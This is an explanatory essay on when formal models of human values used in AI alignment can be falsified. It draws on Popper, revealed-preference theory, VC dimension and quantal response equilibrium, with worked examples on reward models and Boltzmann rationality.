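# When a Formal Model of Human Values Can Be Falsified

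## Formal models of human values and what it would take to refute one

AI alignment is the technical project of making AI systems act according to the values of one or more people. A machine can only optimize for what a programmer can write down. The usual way to write values down, which comes from economics, is to give every outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. Researchers infer the numbers from people's behaviour or from their answers when asked to compare two things. The resulting mathematical model of a person could be wrong, and the behaviour that would show this depends on several parts of the model besides the numbers.

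Models of this kind are common. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 87% used some form of utility maximization, and 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. They gathered the papers by following citations to four influential works on learning from human feedback, so the percentages describe that line of research better than the whole field. Some critics reject equating values with preferences altogether, including Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. But even a model of preferences alone includes claims about how people choose, which data may contradict.

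### The parts of a model

Formal models of human values are built on a utility function, which assigns numbers to options so that a preferred option gets a higher number. For tasks that unfold over time, researchers use a reward function, which is a utility function over the task's states and actions whose values add up over the course of the task. Suppose a person picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. If people always take the option with the higher number, no utility function fits these picks, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

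Real people are less consistent than that, so the model also needs a choice rule, the part that turns utilities into choices or choice probabilities. Most choice rules contain an error term, a random component that lets a person sometimes pick the lower-valued option. The standard rule in alignment research is Boltzmann rationality, which economists call logit choice. If $O$ is the set of options and $r(o)$ the reward of option $o$, the probability of choosing $o$ is

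$$P(o \mid r, O) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(o))}{\sum_{o' \in O} \exp(\beta\, r(o'))}.$$

The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit the person always takes the best option. In between, the person picks the better option more often when the gap in reward is larger. With two options whose rewards differ by 1, a person with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a person with β = 3 does so 95% of the time. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula as the maximum-entropy distribution, roughly the one that makes the fewest extra assumptions, for a person who is content to come within a fixed margin of the best reward on average. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to a plausible alternative, the random-utility models common in marketing research, in which the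 person maximizes utilities that have been randomly shifted up or down.

Boltzmann errors become rarer as the stakes rise but are otherwise random, whereas many human errors are systematic. People respond to how a question is framed, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. To account for such errors, alignment researchers use the concept of a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The policy specifies what the person does in every state, or how likely they are to take each action. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and bias. Boltzmann rationality is one planner. Another is a myopic planner, which neglects rewards that lie far ahead.

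The planner a researcher assumes strongly affects what they infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inference using the true planner with inference that assumed Boltzmann rationality by default, on randomly generated decision problems and a driving task. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality made inference much worse. A planner with the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than the Boltzmann default.

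The model also needs a description of the options. These are obvious when someone puts two things on a table, but much less so in other cases. When a person switches off a robot, Jeon and colleagues interpret the act as a choice between the robot stopping where it is and carrying on with what it was about to do. The researcher assumes these options rather than observing them and, as Jeon and colleagues note, may infer the wrong reward if the assumption is wrong.

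The final assumption, about measurement, is that the recorded answer reports the person's preference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments that people make under instructions, in a cultural context, under time pressure and sometimes despite ambiguity, and notes that a labeler may reward a confident answer that is wrong. *The Specification Trap* (2025) says that rankings record which output a person clicked in a specific context, and that the usual method treats those clicks as samples of underlying preferences.

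### Where the parts sit in two common methods

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Typically, a person demonstrates a task, such as steering a robot across a room, and the researcher treats the demonstration as a choice from all the paths the person could have taken. The Boltzmann formula gives the probability of that path under any candidate reward function. The researcher can multiply this by the candidate's prior probability and rescale to get an updated probability. Some earlier methods made no allowance for error and required the demonstrated path to score at least as high as every alternative.

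A reward model is a neural network that learns from people's comparisons to score the outputs of an AI system. It is the first stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers then train the system to produce outputs that score well. To build one, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the procedure, developers often take a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text, remove its final layer and put in its place a component that outputs a single number. They show people a prompt and two responses and record which one each person prefers. The link between scores and clicks is the Bradley–Terry model:

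$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}},$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. To see it, write out the Boltzmann probability of A against B and divide top and bottom by $\exp(r(A))$. Training then amounts to logistic regression on differences in score, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes: the developers adjust the network until the picks that people made come out as probable as possible.

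*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) says that standard practice is to treat β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of human feedback. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further assumptions: preferences are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), one number per response captures them, only the difference between two numbers matters, and comparisons are independent of one another and unaffected by who did the judging. The last assumption matters a lot because developers pool comparisons from many people. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling yields a single score that depends partly on whom the developers sampled and how they fitted the model, not a neutral human preference.

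| Part of the model | Inverse reinforcement learning | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities | Reward function over states and actions | One score per response to a prompt |
| Choice rule | Usually Boltzmann rationality | Bradley–Terry |
| Planner | Boltzmann by default; a researcher can add biases | The same logistic rule for every labeler, with no systematic bias |
| Options | Everything the person could have done | The two responses on the screen |
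| Measurement | The behaviour was an attempt to get the reward | A click reports a preference |

### What a theory forbids

Karl Popper (1957) argued in *Science* that a good scientific theory forbids certain things from happening, and that the more it forbids, the better it is. He came to this view by comparing Einstein's theory of gravitation with the psychology of Freud and of Alfred Adler. Einstein's theory implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, and it would have been refuted if astronomers had found no shift in 1919. Popper then imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could not think of any human behaviour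 that the theory would fail to fit, and he concluded that what its admirers saw as its greatest strength was a weakness.

*Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper, 1959) gives a more exact version. A theory is falsifiable if it is inconsistent with at least one possible observation statement, and Popper called such statements the theory's potential falsifiers. To count a theory as falsified, rather than just falsifiable, he required a reproducible effect, since a few stray observations may be mistakes.

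Some models include an error term. Boltzmann rationality with a finite β, for example, gives every option some chance of being chosen, so no finite list of choices strictly contradicts the model. It can exclude a pattern of frequencies over many choices, but the researcher has to decide how improbable a record must be before it counts against the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes Popper's demand that such criteria be laid down beforehand. "Falsifiable" therefore always means falsifiable by a stated kind of observation, such as single choices or choice frequencies.

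The physicist Pierre Duhem raised an older difficulty at the start of the twentieth century. A hypothesis yields a prediction only together with auxiliary hypotheses, which are the further assumptions the derivation needs, such as those about instruments and background conditions. When a prediction fails, the scientist learns that something in the group is wrong, but not what. W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to all knowledge, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with two planets. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics implied, astronomers kept the mechanics and rejected the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune. They tried the same approach for Mercury, but the planet they postulated, Vulcan, did not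 exist. Telling good revisions of this sort from bad ones became a central concern of the philosopher Imre Lakatos.

### Four excuses for a cycle

The person in the earlier example picks A over B, B over C and C over A. The utility function rules out these choices only when combined with the other parts of the model, so a defender of the function can blame any of those parts instead.

- Noise: the person ranks A above B above C by small margins and simply slipped on the third pick.
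- Bias: the person has that same ranking but tends to take whichever option comes first on the screen, and in the third comparison C came first.
- A finer description of the options: C next to A is a different thing from C next to B, so the person chose among four options and there was no cycle.
- Bad measurement: the person misread the third question, or clicked the wrong button, and the record does not show what they prefer.

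Any of these may be true, but they also fairly closely match the moves Popper listed as ways to save any theory: adding an ad hoc hypothesis, changing a definition, or doubting the observation. To prevent this, he proposed a methodological rule that scientists may add an auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the theory more testable, though he made an exception for the harmless assumption that a measurement nobody can repeat was an error. By that standard, the bias explanation is acceptable if its defender predicts that the third pick will flip when A comes first, but not if the defender will name a new bias whenever the prediction fails.

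### Unfalsifiable, unidentified or false

People who say a model of values "can't be tested" may mean quite different faults. Three options, A, B and C, are enough to distinguish them. Suppose a person chooses between each pair many times, so that the data are the frequencies with which they choose A over B, B over C, and A over C.

These data cannot falsify a model that can fit any three frequencies. The simplest such model gives each pair its own free probability. The data still determine each of its three parameters exactly.

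A model is not identified if the data do not uniquely determine its parameters. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) define a model as identifiable if no two distinct structures in it are observationally equivalent, meaning they give the same probabilities for practically all possible data. The Bradley–Terry model with a free score for each option fails this condition. Adding 10 to all three scores leaves every probability unchanged, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. Those differences are identified, and they are what matters for choosing between options.

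The Bradley–Terry model is falsifiable. If A beats B 73% of the time, A's score is 1 higher than B's. If B also beats C 73% of the time, B's score is 1 higher than C's, so A's score must be 2 higher than C's and A must beat C 88% of the time. Any other long-run frequency contradicts the model.

*How to assess a model's testability and identifiability* (2000) gives a rule of thumb for each property, based on the rank of the model's Jacobian matrix. The matrix records how much each predicted quantity changes when each parameter changes, and its rank is the number of independent directions in which the predictions can move. A model is testable if the highest rank its Jacobian reaches is smaller than the number of observed quantities, and identified if that rank equals the number of parameters. The Bradley–Terry model here has three parameters, three observed frequencies and rank two, so it is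 testable but not identified. Comparing only the number of parameters with the number of observations would wrongly suggest that the model can fit any data. Fixing C's score at zero does not change which predictions the model can make, but it leaves two parameters, so the model is then both testable and identified.

The same arithmetic shows how small a change can protect the model from refutation. If C is split into "C next to A" and "C next to B", each with its own score, the model has four parameters and rank three, and it fits any three frequencies strictly between 0 and 100%. The extra option removes the only restriction the model placed on these data.

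Finally, a model can be testable and false. Under Bradley–Terry, the chance that one pass through the three pairs produces the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A is at most one in eight, when the three scores are equal. A single cycle is therefore weak evidence against the model, and noise is a reasonable explanation. The probability that the same person produces the same cycle ten times in a row is at most (1/8)^10, or about one in a billion, provided that the errors are independent and the scores don't change. After ten such cycles, Bradley–Terry noise is no longer a plausible explanation, and anyone who wants to keep a single fixed set of utilities has to attribute the cycles to a bias, the description of the options, the record of the answers or the form of the error term.

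## What a utility function rules out, and how redescribing the options protects it

If people made no errors, had no biases and always reported their choices accurately, the model would consist only of a utility function, a description of the options, and the rule that people choose the available option with the highest utility. Economists have studied this simpler model since Paul Samuelson's work of 1938, mostly with data on what people buy, and they know exactly which purchases it rules out. That result depends on keeping the description of the options fixed, because someone defending the model could make any behaviour fit by changing the description after seeing the data.

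### Two purchases that no increasing utility function fits

If someone buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, economists infer that they like the bundle they bought at least as much. Suppose a shopper spends exactly $10 on apples and bread on Monday and again on Tuesday, at different prices.

| Day | Apple | Loaf | What the shopper bought | Cost | Cost of the other day's bundle |
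|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $10 | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $10 | $8 |

On Monday the shopper could have bought Tuesday's bundle for $8 and two more apples with the change. They bought two apples and four loaves instead, so Monday's bundle must be at least as good to them as Tuesday's bundle plus two apples. If more of either good always raises utility, Monday's bundle must then have a higher utility than Tuesday's. But on Tuesday, Monday's bundle cost only $8, and the same reasoning gives Tuesday's bundle the higher utility. No increasing utility function satisfies both conditions. Without the requirement that utility increase, a function could assign every bundle the same number, which would make every purchase a best one and fit any data.

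Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference forbids this kind of reversal between two bundles, but it misses longer cycles. Someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A never reverses a choice between the same two options, so those picks satisfy the weak axiom. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which Hal Varian introduced in 1982, covers chains of any length. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give the standard definition. Let $p_i$ be the prices and $x_i$ the bundle the person bought at observation $i$. Then $x_i$ is directly revealed preferred to $x_j$ if

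$$p_i \cdot x_j \le p_i \cdot x_i,$$

meaning that $x_j$ would have cost no more than what the person bought, and strictly so if it would have cost less. If a chain of such comparisons leads from $x_i$ to $x_j$, GARP forbids $x_j$ from being strictly and directly revealed preferred to $x_i$.

Afriat's theorem, from 1967, implies that GARP captures everything that utility maximization forbids in data of this kind. A finite record of prices and purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some increasing, continuous and concave utility function fits it (concave means, roughly, that returns diminish). This is also equivalent to the existence of a number $U_i$ and a positive number $\lambda_i$ for each observation such that, for every pair,

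$$U_i \le U_j + \lambda_j\, p_j \cdot (x_i - x_j).$$

Here $U_i$ is the utility of bundle $i$ and $\lambda_j$ is the value of an extra dollar at observation $j$. For the shopper above, the inequalities become $U_{Tue} \le U_{Mon} - 2\lambda_{Mon}$ and $U_{Mon} \le U_{Tue} - 2\lambda_{Tue}$. The first requires Tuesday's bundle to have strictly lower utility than Monday's, and the second requires the reverse, so no numbers satisfy both.

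The theorem also shows that these data cannot test some claims about utility. Crawford and De Rock (2013) point out in *Empirical Revealed Preference* that any record that fits some non-satiated utility function also fits a concave one, so no shopping record of this kind could refute concavity. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2010) generalize the idea in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*. They define the falsifiable closure of a theory as the least weakening of it that makes only falsifiable claims. If the data are choices between pairs, the falsifiable closure of "people maximize a utility function" is "people have a complete and transitive ranking", since the further claim that a utility function represents the ranking adds nothing those data could contradict.

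They also prove that this refutable part can always be stated in axioms that each say a certain finite list of observations never occurs together. Transitivity, for example, rules out someone ranking x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, but not x at least as high as z. The observations on these lists depend on what a researcher can record. If the researcher can record that a person ranked one option above another, but never that they failed to, no data will refute the claim that people can rank every pair.

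### When almost anyone would pass

The Monday and Tuesday purchases fail GARP, but few others would. A shopper who spends the full $10 each day fails only by buying more than 3⅓ loaves on Monday and more than 3⅓ apples on Tuesday, which takes over two thirds of the money each day on the more expensive good. Someone who picks a random point on each budget line does this with probability 1/3 on each day and 1/9 on both, so eight out of nine random shoppers pass. If shoppers had $30 on Tuesday, none could fail, because no combination of goods costing $30 on Tuesday would have been affordable on Monday. More observations make the test much harder to pass. Over ten repetitions of the original two days, about 97% of random shoppers would fail.

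Stephen Bronars turned this reasoning into a measure in 1987. A researcher simulates shoppers who choose at random from the budgets that real people faced, and the power of the test is the share of these simulated shoppers who violate GARP. In the example it is 11%. Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991 to subtract what random behaviour would achieve from what people achieve:

$$\text{predictive success} = r - a,$$

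where $r$ is the share of people who pass and $a$, the area, is the share of all possible data that would pass. A value near 1 means that almost everyone passes a test that almost all possible data would fail. A value near 0 means that people do no better than random choosers. If 95% of real shoppers passed the Monday–Tuesday test, their predictive success would be only 0.06. Selten derived the subtraction from axioms, and Crawford and De Rock note that other axioms would give other formulas. Some later measures replace the area with a distance between the model's predictions and possible data.

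Beatty and Crawford (2010), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand*, applied Selten's index to a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers. They wrote that when data satisfy the axioms, it is hard to tell whether the theory has succeeded or "almost anything goes". They also wrote that their results can radically change judgments of how well the theory performs.

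Adding goods can make the test even easier to pass. In an example from Crawford and Tian with two budgets, 82% of possible choices pass with two goods and about 95% pass with three. They prove that, for a fixed number of observations and under mild conditions on prices, the share that fails shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows. To violate GARP, a shopper has to spend more heavily on particular goods at the right times, and when there are many goods, most possible ways to divide the money spread it too evenly. When prices vary as they do in American supermarket data and there are ten observations, over 90% of random choosers pass once there are nine goods. With fifty observations, 95% pass once there are twenty.

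All these figures depend on what "random" means. The usual assumption is uniform choice along the budget line, although few irrational shoppers would buy that way. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, avoid this assumption by keeping each shopper's budgets and shuffling the proportions in which the shopper bought goods among them. They count the real record as evidence of utility maximization only if it is more consistent than the shuffled ones. In their simulations, this test detected near-maximizers better as the number of goods rose, up to sixteen. The loss that Crawford and Tian prove therefore seems to depend partly on how they model random choice.

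People usually fail demanding tests of exact utility maximization. A test can be so demanding that random choices almost never pass it. On the budgets used in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. In *A Three-Stage Experimental Test of Revealed Preference*, Hammond and Traub (2012) designed later budgets around each subject's earlier choices, and only 49% of their 41 students satisfied GARP exactly. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) had 154 people repeatedly divide a budget among three assets, and 20 of them satisfied GARP. Outside the laboratory, *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) reports that 16 of 267 American households (6%) satisfied GARP in their purchases of soda and other drinks.

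Economists usually respond to such results by measuring how far each person is from having a utility function, and rarely conclude that people have none. The usual measure is Afriat's critical cost-efficiency index, the largest fraction to which every budget can be scaled so that the violations disappear. The Monday–Tuesday shopper scores 0.8, because each day they could have bought the other day's bundle for 80% of what they spent. This is a reasonable way to allow for small slips, but it makes the theory easier to satisfy, and the theory sets no minimum score. Varian suggested a threshold of 0.95 and admitted that his reasons were mainly sentimental.

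A high score may be only weak evidence that someone chooses rationally. Cherchye and colleagues found that 84.2% of 494 supermarket shoppers violated GARP, yet the average score was 0.95, which looks nearly rational. They could reject random behaviour at the 1% significance level for only 10% of the shoppers. In a laboratory experiment on giving money away, they could do so for 72% of subjects choosing between two goods and 83% of those choosing among three. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) compared people's scores for risky choices in an experiment with their scores for supermarket purchases and found no correlation on any of four indices, possibly because supermarket scores reflect the prices people faced more than how they choose.

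### How long a questionnaire can be and still prove nothing

A researcher who writes the questions can make a test easy for her theory to pass without altering the answers. In *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, Basu and Echenique (2020) imagine a theorist who wants her theory to succeed and a journal editor who distrusts her. The theorist presents a subject with a list of choices between two options. If her theory could have fitted every possible pattern of answers to that list, the editor learns nothing from its success. Statisticians say the theory shatters such a list. The theory's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the length of the longest list it shatters. On any longer list, at least one pattern of answers would have refuted the theory, whichever questions she picked.

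Suppose the theory is only that people have a complete and transitive ranking of their options. If the theorist asks them to choose between A and B, C and D, E and F, and so on, never using an option twice, some ranking will fit any set of answers. The theory therefore has infinite VC dimension, and choices can contradict it only when some options appear in more than one question.

Basu and Echenique apply the measure to theories of how people choose between bets whose odds they do not know. In expected utility theory, a person assigns one probability to each possible state of the world and picks the bet with the highest expected payoff. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that people favour bets with known odds in ways that no single assignment of probabilities can explain. Economists responded with looser theories. In Choquet expected utility, the weights a person puts on events need not add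 up as probabilities do. In max-min expected utility, a person judges each bet by its lowest expected payoff across a set of probability distributions.

| Theory | VC dimension as states are added | Observations needed with 10 states |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Grows linearly | 11 are enough |
| Choquet expected utility | Grows exponentially | More than 250 |
| Max-min expected utility | Infinite from three states on | No number is enough |

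With 20 states, Choquet expected utility needs more than 180,000 observations.

The infinite entry has a geometric explanation. With three states, every probability distribution is a point in a triangle, and a person's set of distributions can be any convex shape inside it. Each choice between a bet and a sure sum corresponds to a straight line across the triangle, and the person takes the bet only if their whole shape lies on one side of the line. If many lines each cut a separate sliver off a circle in the triangle, a convex shape can reach into any selection of the slivers and stay out of the rest, so every pattern of answers fits, however many lines there are. With two states, the shape is only an interval, which can't fit every pattern once there are enough bets.

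A theory with infinite VC dimension can still be refuted. A theorist can write lists of any length that could never refute it, but other lists may. In the experiment that Dembo and colleagues analysed, for example, two of the three states had unknown probabilities, and nothing in the set-up favoured either. The researchers tested whether people treated those two states alike and never chose an allocation that was plainly worse given the known odds. Max-min theories that treat the two states alike satisfy both requirements, but only one of the 154 subjects met both exactly. Subjects did come closer to these weaker requirements than to expected utility. On the weaker requirements, 68.2% scored above 0.9, compared with 28.6% for expected utility.

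Basu and Echenique draw a similar lesson from their result. Limiting the number of corners the set of distributions may have makes the VC dimension finite. Counting parameters is not a substitute for calculating the VC dimension, because some models with a single parameter have an infinite VC dimension. Basu and Echenique's figures assume that people care only about expected payoffs, and would be higher if the utility function for money were unrestricted.

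### The last apple

The shopper's Monday and Tuesday purchases conflicted only because Tuesday's apples counted as the same good as Monday's. If "Monday apples" and "Tuesday apples" are different goods, the shopper could not have bought Tuesday's bundle on Monday, so the purchases do not conflict. A defender of the utility function can redescribe any data this way. If the descriptions are fine enough that no option appears twice, some ranking will fit the data.

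An unrecorded good has the same effect. Suppose Tuesday's bundle also contained a good that the researcher missed and that would have cost more than $2 on Monday. Then Tuesday's bundle was unaffordable on Monday, and there is no reversal. According to Crawford and De Rock, Varian proved in 1988 that if all the prices or all the quantities of even one good are missing, no record of the other goods can fail the test.

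Redescription is often correct, however. Amartya Sen, in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), describes a dinner guest who politely takes nothing when only one apple is left in the basket, but who would take an apple if there were two. The guest's preference between that apple and nothing reverses when a second apple is added, yet the guest is not confused. Sen also imagines someone who would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The person learns something about the acquaintance from the offer of cocaine, and that changes what tea with them would be like.

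Sen concluded that choices are never consistent or inconsistent by themselves. Taking an apple on one occasion and leaving it on another do not contradict each other the way two statements can. An observer can call them inconsistent only by using something outside the choices, such as the person's aims or the manners they follow. This is a serious difficulty for a model of values, because the researcher wants to infer what the person cares about from their choices, but needs some idea of what the person cares about to know which options are the same.

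John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), tried to say when a finer description is legitimate. His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. Offered mountaineering or home, he goes mountaineering, since staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle. Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. He then has four options, and they fall into a consistent order:

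home (Rome turned down) > Rome > mountains > home (mountains turned down).

Broome saw that if any difference could be enough to count one outcome as two, transitivity would not rule out any preferences. He proposed that outcomes count as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under this rule, Maurice's defence succeeds only if avoiding cowardice is a good reason to care which trip he turned down. A difference in the day of the week would normally not justify treating two outcomes as different.

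The rule makes refutation possible again, but someone has to judge which differences can justify a preference, and choice data do not contain that judgment. For anyone who thinks that reason permits every preference, every difference can justify one, so the rule sets no limit. Maurice's defence also commits him to ranking one way of staying at home above the other. Nobody can offer him that choice, because he can't turn down both trips and also turn down only one. A researcher could ask him which he prefers, but that would test his answers to a hypothetical question rather than his choices.

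### Writing the past into the state

In reinforcement learning, the description of the options includes the state, which is the information about the situation that the reward can depend on. Suppose a person repeatedly faces the same two levers, so there is only one state, and alternates between them. No reward function over these two actions makes alternating better than every other sequence. If one lever has a higher reward, the best policy is always to pull that lever. If the rewards are equal, every sequence is equally good, so the reward function doesn't explain why the person alternates.

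If the state records the last lever pulled, a reward of 1 for switching levers and 0 for repeating makes alternation the unique best policy. But no reward on this state can make repeating the pattern left, left, right, right the only best behaviour, because the person sometimes stays and sometimes switches after pulling left. A state that records the last two pulls can fit that pattern, but not every longer one. If the state contains the entire history, no state recurs, so a researcher can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the person did at each point and 0 to the alternative, which makes any sequence optimal. Restarting the task makes histories recur, unless the state also includes the attempt number.

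Designers of AI systems have ordinary reasons to include some history in the state. A single video frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving, and a person who ate pizza yesterday may want it less today. As with the last apple, the extra detail may be accurate, but it makes the model harder to test because the researcher gets fewer repeated observations, and a reward function, like a ranking, can be shown wrong only when something recurs.

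### What a description fixed in advance forbids

The apple case becomes testable if the researcher commits to a description before collecting the data. If the researcher distinguishes only "the last apple" from "an apple that leaves others in the basket", the guest should choose the same way whether the basket holds two apples or five. If the reason for the distinction is politeness, the guest should also leave the last pear, and should take the last apple when dining alone. Any of these predictions could turn out to be false. A defender who treats every basket as a different case gets no such predictions. Under Popper's rule for auxiliary hypotheses, "the last apple" is a good addition only if it comes with commitments like these, rather than serving only to rescue the theory.

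A researcher can also keep a detailed description of the options and restrict how utility depends on it. Crawford and Tian measured how much more this rules out in a simulation with 24 goods and ten observations, where 99.96% of random choosers satisfy GARP. They then assumed that the goods fall into six groups of four and that a person's ranking within a group does not depend on what they buy outside it. At most 7% of random choosers satisfy that model. If utility is also a sum over the groups, the figure falls to 0.5%. Both models rule out less when the groups are larger. With three groups of eight, the two figures are 73% and 66%.

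The same effect appears in real data. Cherchye and colleagues assumed that utility rises one for one with money spent on everything outside their data. This stricter model fitted the supermarket shoppers less closely, but with it the researchers could distinguish 24% of them from random choosers at the 1% level, up from 10% without the assumption.

Without the mild assumption that more is better, the Monday–Tuesday purchases could not refute anything. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that this assumption also helps a researcher recover the utility function. Even when a theory allows only one utility function for each complete set of preferences, estimates from ever larger finite sets of choices may fail to approach it. If the options pay money and the person always prefers more of it, the estimates do converge for many standard theories. Like the guest's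 manners, the assumption that more money is better comes from outside the choices, and it is unusually hard to dispute.

A researcher has to test restrictions of this kind together with the utility function. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya prove that two hypotheses can jointly rule out data that neither rules out alone, but only if at least one of them makes a claim that data could not refute if it were tested alone. Utility maximization rules out nothing if the options can be described freely, and neither does a list of which options count as the same. Together they rule out the guest leaving one apple and taking another that the list treats as the same. If the guest does this, the data refute the combination, but a defender of the utility function can still argue that the list was wrong.

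## How much behaviour an error term can explain

A shopper who violates GARP may still have a utility function and have made a mistake. Allowing for mistakes makes a model more realistic, but the researcher then has to specify the pattern of mistakes. Boltzmann rationality assumes one particular pattern. If the researcher may choose the pattern after seeing the data, a utility function with known values can fit almost any choice frequencies in a single situation, even if the person chooses the worse option far more often.

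### Errors as shocks to value

The usual way to model slips is to add a random error to the value of each option and assume that the person picks the highest total. If $u_j$ is the value of option $j$ and $\varepsilon_j$ its error, the person picks $j$ when

$$u_j + \varepsilon_j \ge u_k + \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every other option } k.$$

Researchers normally require each error to average zero. Boltzmann rationality is the special case in which the errors are independent and all follow the same extreme value distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve.

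Psychologists first used such models for perception. People asked which of two lights is brighter rarely err when the difference is large, but do little better than guess when it is tiny. Here the error is a misperception. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) points out that the error can also stand for things the person cares about but the researcher left out. This ambiguity is a problem for a model of human values, because its error term may include part of what the person wants.

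Economists apply the same idea to games. In a Nash equilibrium, every player chooses a best response to what the others do. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium (QRE) in 1995. In a QRE, each player chooses the option with the highest expected payoff after an error has been added to each payoff. The expected payoffs depend on how often the other players, who are equally prone to error, choose each of their own options. QRE fitted laboratory data on auctions, bargaining and coordination much better than Nash equilibrium did, and by 2004 Colin Camerer and two co-authors were recommending it as the new benchmark for other models. Haile and his co-authors asked how much evidence a good fit provides for QRE.

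### A perfect fit to the wrong choice

A good fit may be no evidence for a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) model. For any finite game in which the players move simultaneously, and any choice frequencies strictly between 0 and 100%, some distribution of mean-zero errors makes those frequencies a QRE. This remains true if the errors on a player's options must be independent, or if they may be dependent but must all have the same distribution. The result also applies to one person choosing alone among options with known payoffs.

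The proof for two options needs only arithmetic. Suppose option 1 is worth 0 and option 2 is worth 1, and a person picks option 1, the worse one, 90% of the time. Let the error on option 2 be +0.25 or −0.25 with equal probability, and let the error on option 1 be independent of it and distributed as follows.

| Error on option 1 | Probability | Total for option 1 | Total for option 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
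| +1.5 | 90% | 1.5 | 0.75 or 1.25 | Option 1 |
| −13.5 | 10% | −13.5 | 0.75 or 1.25 | Option 2 |

The error on option 1 averages zero, since 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.1 × 13.5, and the model fits the data perfectly. To fit any other frequency $p$, the researcher gives option 1 an error of +1.5 with probability $p$ and −1.5$p$/(1 − $p$) otherwise. Smooth distributions can fit these frequencies too.

These errors look contrived. They average zero, but the person overrates the worse option nine times in ten and underrates it enormously on the tenth. Requiring both options to have the same error distribution still allows the worse option to be overrated most of the time if the errors can be correlated. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey give a simple example in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2005). Option 2's error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10. Option 1's error is that number plus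 2, except that anything above 10 wraps around to the bottom of the range, so both errors have the same distribution. Option 1 is worth 1 less than option 2, but in 90% of draws its error is 2 higher, which more than makes up the difference.

With more options, the researcher can make the errors so large that their signs determine the choice, whatever the payoffs. Suppose a person picks three options 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The researcher can give option 1 an error that is positive half the time and so large that the option wins whenever the error is positive and loses whenever it is negative. Option 2 can have a smaller error that is positive 60% of the time and still large enough to determine whether it beats option 3. When option 1 loses, option 2 then wins 60% of the time, which is 30% of all choices, and option 3 wins the remaining 20%.

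Games are no harder to handle, because the observed frequencies of the opponents' actions determine a player's expected payoffs. The researcher can therefore repeat the construction for each player separately. Collecting more data on the same game does not help falsify the model, because the theorem applies even to the exact long-run frequencies.

### What Boltzmann rationality forbids

A Boltzmann chooser picks the worse of two options at most half the time, whatever the value of β. The 90% chooser therefore refutes Boltzmann rationality if the researcher knows which option is worse. With three options, the restriction is much tighter. If they are worth 0, 1 and 2, each step up in value multiplies the probability by the same factor. A Boltzmann chooser who picks the best option 57% of the time must therefore pick the middle one 29% of the time and the worst 14%.

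The restriction is tighter in some games than in others. Haile and colleagues discuss a game with three actions, one of which players avoid at almost any level of error. If people do avoid it, a logit QRE can fit practically any division between the other two actions, as long as a particular one is chosen at least as often as the other. They recommend simulating the range of outcomes a model allows in each game before interpreting its fit, much as Bronars did for tests of GARP.

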